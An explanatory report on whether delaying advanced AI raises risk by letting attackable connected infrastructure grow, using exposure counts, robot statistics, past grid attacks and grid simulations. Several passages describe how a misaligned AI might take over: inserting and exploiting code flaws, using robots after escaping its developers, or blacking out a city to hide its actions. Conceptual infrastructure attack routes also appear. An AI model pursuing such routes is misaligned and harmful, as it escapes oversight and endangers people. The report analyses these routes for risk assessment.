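# Does Delaying Advanced AI Increase Risk by Letting Attackable Connected Infrastructure Accumulate?

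## The argument and its premises

Networked computers now run much of the machinery that people depend on, including power grids, water works, hospital equipment, cars, warehouse robots and factory lines. These physical systems are called connected infrastructure, and an outsider can reach some of their software over the internet. The computers that run the physical processes are called operational technology, as distinct from the office computers that handle email, payroll and records, where an intruder can steal or scramble information. An intruder who breaks into operational technology can open a circuit breaker or change the dose of a chemical in drinking water.

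Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is a far stronger form of it. Many people who fear advanced AI want it to arrive later, and "delay" here means any measure with that effect, including a pause, a speed limit or a ban. The usual case for delay is that it gives people more time to make AI safe. But one argument holds that delay increases risk because machinery keeps going online in the meantime. If something then goes wrong with AI, during the delay or at the end of it, there will be more machines that an attacker could damage or seize.

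A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could act on the physical world more easily if more machines were connected to networks. In a sparse world, few machines are connected. Operators turn valves by hand, cars take no remote commands, and factories stop when their workers go home. The AI can copy itself between servers, steal money and deceive people by email, but it needs people to carry out nearly every physical act, and they may refuse or tell others. In a dense world, a single manufacturer sends nightly software updates to a million driverless cars, robots staff the warehouses, and factories run through the night with nobody in them. The same AI could get physical work done there by breaking into a handful of companies. A delay moves the AI's arrival only part of the way from something like the sparse world towards something like the dense one,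 and the size of the shift depends on how much machinery goes online during the delay.

The outcome that people fear most in either world is takeover, an irreversible loss of human control to AI. Takeover does not obviously require physical machines. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) lists several ways an AI with undesirable goals might gain power, none of which requires a robot: winning human trust, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers, and forming coalitions with people and other AI systems. It also says that AI systems could insert flaws into code they help write, then exploit those flaws to control the systems behind banking, supply chains and armed forces. That method does become more dangerous as more of the physical world runs on code.

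Exposure, the amount of physical capability that an attacker could reach and misuse, is a better measure of the danger than the number of connected devices. A million networked thermostats may add less exposure than one carelessly run control room at a dam. A factory robot adds almost none if it obeys only commands from inside the building and has a stop button that cuts its power. Hardening means lowering exposure or limiting the harm, for example by removing flaws, separating networks and keeping manual controls. It can therefore reduce exposure even as the number of machines grows.

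### Malicious software during the wait

An early published form of the argument is a single sentence in a 2018 paper by Turchin and Denkenberger. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen ways AI could kill everyone or end civilisation by how capable the AI is. The sentence is in the part on narrow AI, which may be superhuman at one kind of task but has no general intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine computer viruses equipped with narrow AI that could model their surroundings, adapt to many kinds of hardware, search for software flaws and write phishing emails that look like part of an ongoing conversation. They write that this threat "becomes greater if the creation of superintelligent AI is delayed" and dangerous hardware is widespread.

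The attacker in that sentence is malicious software that people write and release while no superintelligence exists, so it is a misreading to cite the sentence as showing that a late superintelligence would be more dangerous than an early one. The sentence also has two conditions, delay and widespread hardware, and delay alone does not produce widespread hardware. Turchin and Denkenberger connect the two a little further on. They expect automation to keep spreading, so a later attack would have more hardware to infect. They say the severity of an attack depends on the number of machines and the power of each. A virus in the control systems of nuclear weapons would not need to infect many machines. At the other extreme, they describe an attack on billions of sophisticated and largely autonomous robots, which they think could cause human extinction.

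Delay also matters to them because they regard superintelligence as humanity's best chance of controlling other dangerous technologies, above all biotechnology. They expect that putting it off for decades out of fear would raise the risks from those technologies. This reason holds only if the superintelligence does what people want, which is the point in doubt.

Their own qualifications weaken the claim considerably. They think a virus that hit only one domain, such as cars or home devices, would not cause extinction. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies might have time to prepare. People could also switch off the most vulnerable systems. They add that the danger returns if there is a sudden breakthrough or a synchronised surprise attack. The same is true if someone releases many viruses at once, or a single one able to infect nearly every computer, and designs them to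 do the greatest possible damage.

Switching off the computers looks like the weakest of these reassurances. Power generation, transport and food production could once run without computers, but Turchin and Denkenberger write that as these systems become more computerised, turning the computers off will leave people without food, heating and medication. If they are right, the growth of connected infrastructure gives an attacker more to use and also makes switching off more harmful. Whether a given plant can still run by hand may then matter more than how many devices it has.

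This argument lists possibilities and leaves their probabilities to future work. A period of strong but narrow AI also may not be harmful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) includes the same sequence, with AI becoming superhuman at hacking long before it does so generally, among its hopeful possibilities, because it would give society more time to respond. Attackers and defenders could both use that time. Which of them would use it better is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a phone, which its maker can patch overnight, and a pumping station with twenty-year-old controllers.

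### Superintelligence among robots and weapons

In another version of the argument, found in online discussion of AI safety, the danger is the superintelligence itself. On this view, AI improves over years rather than days, and people meanwhile put it in charge of weapons and of keeping factories at full output, especially during a war. An AI already in those positions needs much less calculation and creativity to take over than one that must invent its own means from scratch. It would therefore be better to meet superintelligence now than in a world of robots and autonomous weapons, so a pause looks less attractive. Put starkly, the choice is between researchers finding the best possible algorithms for existing computers within a year or two, and finding them in five to ten years, in a world with new kinds of chips, robots everywhere and perhaps a war between autonomous armies.

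That comparison mixes several concerns, and only the robots and the weapons belong to the argument about infrastructure. The new chips are a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that builds up and that a developer can later use all at once. They would be a worry even without robots. War is also a separate concern. The comparison also omits a large difference in the time left for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The quick branch leaves a year or two for this work, while the slow branch leaves five or ten.

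Published work supports the mechanism, though not the conclusion. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, uses the "computational complexity" of human extinction to mean how hard a problem an AI would have to solve to cause it. Better tools, such as machines for reading and synthesising DNA, make the problem easier, so a less intelligent AI will suffice as tools improve. He adds that an AI with access to existing weapons does not need to build any. Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 catalogue has a similar passage about "young AI", a system slightly above human level that has escaped its developers and is short of time. They expect it to choose crude means, and their list includes a virus that affects the many robots already in existence. They also cite Kaj Sotala for the idea that an AI could become able to take over without first improving itself.

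Turchin distinguishes whether a catastrophe is possible from whether it occurs, since global nuclear war has been possible for decades and has not happened. The mechanism has another limit. If a takeover requires some minimum capability, and robots and weapons lower that minimum, they change the outcome only for an AI between the new minimum and the old one, because any other AI would succeed or fail regardless. The takeover version of the argument is therefore strongest if AI passes slowly through this range, as its online form assumes, and weak if AI jumps across it.

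### Risk while waiting and risk on arrival

The virus argument and the takeover argument concern different stretches of time. Write *W* for the risk while waiting, the chance of catastrophe during the delay, before advanced AI arrives. Write *A* for the risk on arrival, the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe once it exists. The world has to come through both, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − *W*)(1 − *A*).

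With *W* at 2 per cent and *A* at 20 per cent, for instance, the total is 21.6 per cent.

A longer delay raises *W* almost by definition, since it leaves more time for anything to happen. The stronger claim in the virus argument is that each further year of waiting is more dangerous than the one before, because more hardware is in reach. In the bold version of the takeover argument, delay raises *A*. In a more modest version, *A* still falls as alignment research advances, but more slowly than it would in a world without robots.

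*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Step risk is concentrated around a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, delay reduces total existential risk as long as each year adds less than about one point of other existential risk. Natural hazards add only about 0.0001 points a year. McAleese calls the estimates for AI very uncertain, but they give a sense of scale. For attacks on infrastructure to make delay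 the riskier choice through *W* alone, they would have to add something like a percentage point of existential risk every year, and an attack that blacks out a country for a month does not count towards that.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares deciding when to launch superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering risky surgery. Each day without the operation adds a small risk of death, but a more skilful surgeon may be available next year if the patient lives that long. Bostrom finds that launching fairly soon is often better even when the chance of disaster is high, in many cases with a brief pause just before full deployment. He also warns that badly executed pauses could do more harm than good. His result shouldn't be applied here, because he weighs the interests of people now alive, and their main loss from waiting is ordinary death,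 about 170,000 people a day, rather than attacks on machinery.

In the surgery comparison, waiting tends to make the operation safer, whereas the takeover argument implies that delaying advanced AI makes it more dangerous. McAleese allows for such effects, naming war and a hardware overhang as factors that could increase AI risk. The accumulation of robots and autonomous weapons would be another.

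The size of *W* also depends on which AI is in use when the delay begins. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.0282 to the accumulated hazard during the wait and reduces the hazard afterwards by 0.201. The increase is small because the model that stays in use is not yet very dangerous. The reduction is larger because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer then passes through the later, riskier stages faster. If the same pause starts after month 12.8, it raises risk overall. These figures hold only for that scenario, but the dependence on the starting date ought to carry over to infrastructure, so that a freeze adds less risk during the wait if it begins before AI can break into operational technology than if it begins shortly after.

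### Target, body and life support

Machinery could matter to a catastrophe in three ways, and different machinery matters for each.

Connected infrastructure can be a target. An attacker breaks it or turns it off, and people are harmed by going without power, water or food. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that large-scale failure of this kind could lead to famine and the collapse of technological civilisation. Infrastructure is a better target the more people depend on it and the longer it takes to repair, so a waterworks is an excellent target even though an attacker could not use it to conquer anything. Harm is also possible without an attacker. According to *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), once AI systems can run large parts of society, their failures could bring down several critical systems at once.

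An attacker may also want to take control of machinery and keep it working, because a fleet of vehicles, drones or robots lets software act in the physical world. Hacking is one way to gain control, but people may also simply hand it over, and better passwords don't help against an AI that already has access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes two paths into a "state of vulnerability": people give an advanced AI a range of critical permissions in a high-stakes setting, or AI systems bring the situation about themselves. Competition encourages people to hand over permissions. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* argues that companies and armed forces may have to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions or lose to rivals that do.

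Finally, machinery can keep an AI running. An AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people currently provide. Until AI systems are self-sufficient, meaning they can keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour, an AI that destroyed human society would soon lose its own servers. Estimates of when AI will become self-sufficient differ widely. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20. On Cotra's estimate, a five-year delay could push the arrival of advanced AI past the point of self-sufficiency, but on Lee's it would hardly matter in this respect.

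These roles partly conflict. An AI that still depends on the grid has a strong reason not to wreck it, whereas a human attacker with a grudge or a war to win does not. Infrastructure's role as a target therefore adds mostly to the risk while waiting for advanced AI, and its roles as body and life support add mostly to the risk when that AI arrives. There are exceptions, since an AI might black out a city for a day to hide something else it is doing, and people can hijack drones.

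### The five premises

The argument that delay increases risk needs all of the following.

1. Exposure grows if protection stays at its present standard. More devices are not enough; an attacker has to be able to reach more physical capability each year. The next section tests this premise with figures on how much connected infrastructure exists and how fast it grows.

2. Greater exposure makes catastrophe likelier or worse. This could hold for targets and fail for bodies, or the reverse, so three sections test it. They deal with the harm that an attack on infrastructure can do, with attacks that use existing AI during a delay, and with whether robots and automated factories make a takeover easier.

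3. The growth continues during a delay. Stopping the training of new models need not stop anyone from installing machines that run on old ones. Tom Reed, summarising an interview, describes a "product overhang", years of further use that society could get out of models it already has, and one participant in a forum exchange under *ai risks are not fundamentally unique* expects robotics to keep advancing through a pause. The section on whether delaying AI also delays the infrastructure tests this premise.

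4. Hardening does not cancel the growth. Replacing controllers and separating networks is slow physical work, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* includes the general point that in some fields protective measures rely more than the risks do on real-world activity, which AI is less able to speed up. That point cuts both ways, because slow work is exactly the kind that profits from extra years. The section on whether defences improve faster than exposure grows tests this premise.

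5. Gains in alignment do not outweigh the added danger. The section on what delay gains for alignment research tests this premise, and the worked calculation after it sets those gains against the costs.

Even if the first four premises are all true, delay could still lower total risk, provided alignment research reduces *A* fast enough. The argument can also be partly right. Someone might accept that delay gives human attackers a richer set of targets but reject the claim that robots would make much difference to a superintelligence, or the reverse.

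Even if every premise holds, there are responses other than speeding up AI. The third and fourth premises describe human behavior, which could change. Extending the delay to autonomous weapons and general-purpose robots would weaken the third premise, and pairing it with money and deadlines for hardening infrastructure would weaken the fourth.

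## How much connected infrastructure exists and how fast it grows

The number of machines that software can operate is rising quickly, in some classes by a third or more each year. But the first premise is about exposure, and the closest thing to a direct measure of it is the number of industrial controllers that anyone on the internet can contact. That number has barely changed since 2024.

### Controllers open to the internet

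An industrial controller is a rugged computer that starts pumps, opens valves and trips circuit breakers. It should be on a private network, but some owners connect theirs to the public internet so that staff or contractors can adjust it remotely. Several companies look for these controllers by sending short messages in industrial protocols to internet addresses around the world and recording which addresses reply.

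In *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), Censys, one of these companies, puts the number at about 134,000 in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, gives the interval as two and a half years, which works out at growth of about 1.5 per cent a year. Censys' method can detect fast growth, since it also found a 63 per cent rise in nine months in AI software open to the internet. According to Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, the monthly count of exposed addresses by Bitsight, another scanning company, peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year. It did not reach the more than 200,000 a month that Bitsight's 2024 trend had pointed to.

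The two companies agree on the trend but not on the level, and neither figure is an exact count of machines. Bitsight's covers 13 protocols, and a version with 15 comes to about 180,000. Many devices change address often, so one controller can be counted more than once. Some replies come from honeypots, which are decoys that researchers and defenders set up to attract intruders. Censys has also published two figures for 2024. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported a Censys count of more than 145,000, but Censys now gives 129,000. This year's count is 8 per cent below the older figure. A rise of 4 per cent is small beside differences like these, so the scans support little more than "roughly flat".

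Growth seems to have been faster before that. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, noted a rise of about 30,000 exposed industrial systems over the three years from 2021, in data from both Censys and a rival search engine, Shodan. If the total was near 145,000 at the end of that period, it had grown by about 8 per cent a year.

The flat world total also combines a fall in Europe with a rise elsewhere. Europe's share fell from 36.5 to 32 per cent, which on Censys's totals means about 4,000 fewer exposed addresses in Europe and 9,000 more elsewhere, an 11 per cent rise. Censys mentions European security rules as a possible cause but says its data cannot establish one. Censys's *ICS & Iran, Part 2* tracked four products that Iranian hackers had attacked or shown an interest in, and found that the number of each online fell by between 2.8 and 30.9 per cent from June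 2025 to March 2026. Publicity may have contributed to these falls.

Each address can offer attackers more ways in even if the number of addresses stays constant. Umbelino points out that newer controllers come with web servers, file-transfer services and direct links to cloud platforms, any of which may have flaws. Bitsight found in its scans that exposure through these services rose gradually during 2025.

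Solar equipment is harder to summarise because the number of devices exposed to the internet has fallen sharply for one product and risen sharply for another. In May 2025 the security company Forescout found almost 35,000 exposed solar devices from 42 makers, including inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses. Forescout gives no earlier total, so the overall trend is unclear, but it does give the history of two products. In December 2014 researchers counted 80,000 exposed units of the Sunny WebBox, a monitoring device. They worked with its maker, SMA, and nine months later 9,500 remained. About 11,000 were still online in 2025, ten years after SMA stopped making them. Exposed units of the SolarView Compact rose from about 600 in 2023 to nearly 3,000 in 2025.

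### Robots, chargers and cars

The best long series is for industrial robots, and it comes from a trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025. Evertiq (2025) gives the federation's figure for the year before, 4,664,000. The growth rate is therefore

5,000,000 ÷ 4,664,000 − 1 = 7.2 per cent.

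The IFR itself reports growth of 9 per cent. That would bring the total to 5.08 million, so the IFR probably rounded its headline figure, though it may also have revised the earlier one. It also reports that the stock has more than doubled in seven years, which implies average growth of at least 10 per cent a year over that period.

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by only 340,000 to 420,000, so at least 180,000 older robots must have left service. New robots are more likely than the ones they replace to have a network connection, so the number of connected robots may be growing faster than the total. China accounted for 59 per cent of the new robots. Its installations rose by 20 per cent from 2024, while installations fell by 19 per cent in Japan and 8 per cent in Germany.

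The number of robots is only a rough guide to how many factories could run without people. IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* reports 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in Western Europe in 2024, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. Even in Western Europe, there were about 37 employees for each robot. Some plants are far more automated than average, but we can't tell from these averages how many.

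Robot numbers are growing faster outside factories than inside them. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an IFR press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, up 24 per cent, nearly half for transport and logistics. Sales of household robots rose 37 per cent to 34.2 million. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing one annual report with another.

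Counts of humanoid robots vary most. The IFR's figure for 2025 is about 7,000, but it includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres sold for commercial and professional use. The market researcher IDC counted about 18,000 of all sizes, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported in January that the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, and Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported a count of about 16,000 from another firm, Counterpoint. Much of the gap comes from whether smaller robots are included. The largest maker, AgiBot, shipped about 5,200 humanoids by IDC's count, and only 1,300 of them were full-size.

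Robot shipments are growing fast. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, up nearly 300 per cent on the year before, and a count that TechNode (2026) published in August shows a rise from 5,100 to 19,100. The two sources differ on how the robots are used. TechNode's figures put over 70 per cent in industrial and commercial use, while Counterpoint assigns over 60 per cent to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and only 18 per cent to manufacturing and warehouses. Both could be right if "commercial" includes hiring robots out for shows. This disagreement matters more than the gap of about 3,000 robots between the totals, because a robot that dances at trade fairs adds less exposure to attack than one that moves stock in a warehouse.

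Chargers for electric cars are a larger class. There were more than 7 million public charging points at the end of 2025, nearly 1.8 million of them new that year, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited by Down To Earth. The previous year's edition of the IEA's *Global EV Outlook* put the total at over 5 million, according to Eco-Movement, which supplies the agency with data. *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that there are another 43 million private points, mostly in homes, and 76 million electric cars. The number of electric cars is only a rough proxy for the number of cars whose makers can change their software remotely, because it omits petrol cars with that feature and may include electric cars without it. It also doesn't count driverless cars separately.

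If recent rates continued through a five-year delay, the classes would end up very far apart.

| Class | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth per year | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed industrial controllers (Censys) | 129,000 in 2024 | 134,000 in early 2026 | about 1.5% | 1.08 |
| Industrial robots in use (IFR) | 4.66 million in 2024 | 5 million in 2025 | 7–9% | 1.4–1.5 |
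| Electric vehicles (IEA) | 76 million cars in 2025 | up to 510 million in 2035 (projected) | about 20% | 2.5 |
| Public charging points (Down To Earth) | about 5.2 million in 2024 | 7 million in 2025 | about 34% | 4.3 |

The last row is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Growth of 34 per cent seldom lasts five years, and electric car sales fell by about 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The table omits humanoid robots because extrapolating their growth gives implausible numbers. Shipments that quadrupled every year would be about a thousand times larger after five years.

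### From devices to exposure

A machine adds to exposure only if it meets four conditions. An attacker can reach it, it has a usable flaw or a weak login, it controls something physical, and no independent safeguard stops the action. For a class of *N* similar machines,

exposed machines = *N* × *r* × *f* × *p* × *u*,

where *r* is the share that an attacker can reach, *f* the share of those with a usable flaw or weak login, *p* the share of those that control something physical, and *u* the share of those without an independent safeguard. Multiplying the result by what each machine can physically do gives the exposure of the class. The table above deals mostly with *N*.

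Internet scans are the closest measure of how many machines can be reached, but they only cover machines connected directly to the internet. A controller that never replies to a scan may still be reachable through an office network, a contractor's laptop or its manufacturer's server. Censys finds about 70 per cent of exposed controllers on consumer and mobile networks, often at remote pumps, wells and substations, and warns that the public record for such an address tends to name the phone company instead of the operator. Operators can also be wrong about their own equipment, and their inventories may omit the modem that connects a controller. On the other hand, millions of the 5 million industrial robots may be on properly isolated networks.

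An attacker who can reach a controller can often get in easily. The most widespread industrial protocol, Modbus, has no built-in security, so any device that can contact a Modbus controller can read its data and change its settings. Most such protocols have secure versions, but Umbelino writes that few sites have adopted them, partly because the hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years. More than 80 per cent of the controllers in Censys's scans also run an ordinary service such as a web page or remote login, and Pogorelec notes that an intruder may not need to understand industrial protocols as a result. Forescout found 27 versions of SolarView software online, and none was the latest.

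Many exposed devices control rather little. Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* describes a Censys search that found more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, over half of them using protocols for building automation, such as heating and lighting. The remaining 18,000 were more likely to run industrial equipment. Criminals who hijacked 800 SolarView devices in Japan used them to steal from bank accounts and left the solar panels alone. By contrast, *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that fridges warmed up at more than 100 European shops this autumn in suspected attacks on internet-exposed refrigeration controllers.

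Safeguards are the least visible of the four. An internet scan does not detect a relief valve, for example, which opens at a set pressure whatever the controller commands. Safeguards help only if they are independent of the controller. If the same controller runs the pump and the alarm, an intruder who takes it over can also silence the alarm. Power grids have a similar problem. Substations contain protection relays, which cut off a line when it develops a fault, and Umbelino lists direct access to those relays among the dangers of exposing one common substation protocol.

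The number of machines can double while exposure falls. Suppose a country has 100,000 controllers. Attackers can reach 10 per cent of them, half of those have a usable flaw, 40 per cent of those control something physical, and half of those lack an independent safeguard:

100,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1,000 exposed machines.

Some years later there are 200,000 controllers. Owners have moved most of them behind private networks, replaced some old equipment and added safeguards, so the reachable share is now 4 per cent, while the shares with a flaw and without a safeguard have each fallen to 40 per cent:

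200,000 × 0.04 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 512 exposed machines.

These numbers are invented, but the drop in reach is less steep than the real drop for the Sunny WebBox, whose exposed units fell by 88 per cent in nine months.

The premise assumes that protection stays at its present standard, which here means that the four shares stay fixed. Exposure then grows exactly as fast as the number of machines, so the premise is close to true by arithmetic wherever that number is rising. The flat scans suggest that the shares are not staying fixed, at least for controllers with a direct internet connection, because more equipment has presumably gone into service since 2024 while the number reachable from the internet has hardly changed. To keep exposure level, the product of the four shares would have to fall by about 8 per cent a year for industrial robots, at the IFR's growth rate, and by about 25 per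 cent a year for public chargers. The reduction for robots looks achievable, but the one for chargers would take an unusually determined effort, because most chargers are new and their owners mean to run them for years.

### Central control and shared software

The formula's assumption that an attacker breaks into each machine separately is wrong for a growing share of machines, because one company can often command them all.

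A manufacturer might have 500,000 home inverters in use, each rated at 5 kilowatts. Each inverter connects out to the manufacturer's cloud service and refuses incoming connections, so an internet scan finds none of them. But certain employees can log in to that service and switch off any inverter. Someone who stole one of their logins could switch off all 500,000, which in full sun would remove 2.5 gigawatts from the grid, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The 35,000 solar devices that Forescout found would total only 175 megawatts even if every one were a 5-kilowatt inverter, and an attacker would have to break into each one separately.

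Forescout makes the same comparison and judges that attacks through exposed interfaces would probably affect the grid less than attacks through the cloud, because cloud-managed devices greatly outnumber exposed ones. Forescout (2025) described 46 flaws in the products of three leading inverter makers, including some that let an outsider take over one maker's devices through its cloud service. All three makers have since fixed the flaws.

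An update server gives the same kind of reach. A car can refuse software that lacks its manufacturer's digital signature, but that check doesn't stop an intruder inside the company who can sign code with the manufacturer's key. The whole fleet might then install that code overnight.

Breaking into *n* unrelated machines takes roughly *n* times the effort of breaking into one. But breaking into a central server takes the same effort whether it controls a thousand machines or a million, so each machine the company sells increases exposure even if it creates no new way in.

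Shared software has a weaker form of this effect, since an attacker needs to find a flaw only once but must still reach each site. Umbelino cites CODESYS, software that runs inside controllers from more than 500 manufacturers. Identical set-ups have the same effect even when the software has no flaw. If a contractor installs controllers at twenty sites with the same password and the same open connection, an attacker who gets into one can get into the other nineteen.

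Shared control also makes failures happen together, which a count of devices does not show. For catastrophe, this matters more than the average number of failures. If 1,000 waterworks each have a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack in a given year, and the attacks are unrelated, about ten fail each year and almost never as many as thirty. Neighbouring utilities and repair crews can probably cope with that. If all 1,000 instead depend on one remote-access service, which itself has a 1 per cent chance of falling to an attacker each year, the long-run average is still ten failures a year. But all 1,000 fail at once about once a century, and none fail in the other years.

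Central control also helps defenders. A manufacturer can repair its whole fleet with one update. It can also limit what a single login can do, such as by requiring two people to approve a command, or by sending each update to 1 per cent of the fleet a day before the rest. A large fleet with such limits may be less exposed than a small one without them.

This could matter most for humanoid robots during a delay. They are the fastest-growing class, and on Counterpoint's figures two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of those shipped in the first half of 2026. According to the IFR release, current models often need a person to operate them remotely, so some of them accept outside commands by design. If the makers keep that access after a sale, exposure from humanoids will depend much more on how well a few companies secure their servers than on whether the count is 7,000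 or 18,000.

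## How much harm an attack on connected infrastructure can do

Hackers have cut off power to hundreds of thousands of customers and stopped a car maker's factories for five weeks, but no known cyberattack on infrastructure has killed large numbers of people. Past attacks alone therefore can't establish the premise that greater exposure makes catastrophe more likely or worse. Supporting it also requires simulations of larger attacks and evidence from long infrastructure failures with other causes, such as hurricanes.

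### Attacks so far

In December 2015 intruders got into the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and disconnected 30 substations. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) reports that about 225,000 customers lost power and that the disconnection lasted three hours. A year later a second attack, with more advanced malicious software, blacked out part of Kyiv for over an hour. Both times, staff restored the supply by switching to manual operation. In 2015 crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. This worked because the heavy equipment was intact and the crews knew how to run it without computers.

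The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, was broader but did less harm. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid companies but kept generating power. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data.

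The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* says the attack hit the control systems at about 7 a.m. and shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system. Recovery began about half an hour later, while the intruders were still in the network. Managers at first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance. Staff reset the controllers, reloaded their programs from backups and got the plant running again before any customer lost heat or electricity.

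By far the most expensive of these incidents was an attack on Jaguar Land Rover, a British car maker rather than a public utility. The company halted production on 1 September 2025 after the attack. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* cites figures from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades such incidents. The Centre put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion, more than half of it borne by the company, and the number of businesses affected at about 5,000. The trade outlet teiss reports that factories restarted in phases from early October and that the government backed a £1.5 billion loan.

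| Incident | Who was affected | Duration | Cost | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | 3 hours | No agreed figure | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Part of Kyiv | Over 1 hour | No agreed figure | Staff switched to manual operation |
| Poland, 2025 (smaller plant) | No customer lost supply; the plant heats 50,000 people's homes | Short outage; recovery began in about 30 minutes | No agreed figure | Staff reset controllers and reloaded backups |
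| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About 5,000 businesses | 5 weeks; full recovery expected in January 2026 | £1.9 billion | Phased restart |

The Jaguar Land Rover case is hard to reconcile with any measure of harm based on exposure. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* puts the cost at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and adds that the long-term cost could be higher if the attack significantly affected operational technology. The central estimate therefore seems to assume that it did not. If so, the attackers stopped the factories for five weeks without needing to seize any robots, because the company could not order parts, track stock or bill customers.

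Attacks became more frequent in 2026 but not much more harmful. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) describes a small British generator that was down for four days in July, with no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply. *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* (Vicens, 2026) reports attacks on more than 30 community water systems in the state over two days that month. Officials did not ask residents to change what they drank, according to *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (ABC News, 2026).

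*Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) attributes Kyiv's prolonged outages this December to Russian strikes on energy infrastructure. The hackers only replaced the electricity company's homepage with a propaganda image. Replacing a damaged transformer takes far longer than reloading a controller's software, so an attacker who wants a long outage and has missiles will probably use them.

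However, this record is only weak evidence about the worst case, because criminals want payment and governments may be saving their best access for a war.

### Household devices and the power grid

Electricity supply has to match demand from one second to the next. When demand jumps, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. That leaves less supply for the same demand, so more generators may disconnect.

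Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, examined whether an attacker could start this process from people's homes, without entering the grid's own computers. They assumed that the attacker already controlled many internet-connected appliances, such as 1-kilowatt air conditioners and 5-kilowatt water heaters, and could switch them all on at once. In one simulation, switching on 90,000 air conditioners raised demand by 30 per cent and made every generator disconnect. In another, of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, switching on 210,000 air conditioners raised demand by only 1 per cent but led to 263 line failures and cut off 86 per cent of demand.

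The first result comes from a textbook model of a grid with nine connection points. In that model, 90,000 air conditioners drew 90 megawatts, or 30 per cent of demand, so the whole grid was supplying about 300 megawatts, roughly what a small city uses.

Huang and colleagues reran the attack on a model of a real North American region with more than 5,000 connection points and about 82,000 megawatts of demand. They also included the equipment that protects a grid. The most important protection is load shedding, in which relays automatically cut off blocks of customers when the frequency drops, but spare hospitals and other critical users. In their model, the relays cut 5 per cent of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, and more at two lower thresholds, up to 25 per cent in total.

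| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | 0.8 million | Frequency dips to 59.875 hertz and no protection is needed |
| Up 10% | 8 million | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand and the grid stabilises |
| Up 30% | 24 million | Load shedding cuts up to 25% of demand; parts of the grid drift to different frequencies, but no generator disconnects |
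| Down 30% | 24 million, already running | Generators supplying 25% of output disconnect and the frequency returns to near 60 hertz |

Another test by Huang and colleagues shows how much of the disagreement comes from load shedding. They raised demand by 15 per cent on the nine-point grid that Soltan and colleagues had used. All three generators disconnected without load shedding, but when the grid cut off 15 per cent of demand, every generator and line stayed connected.

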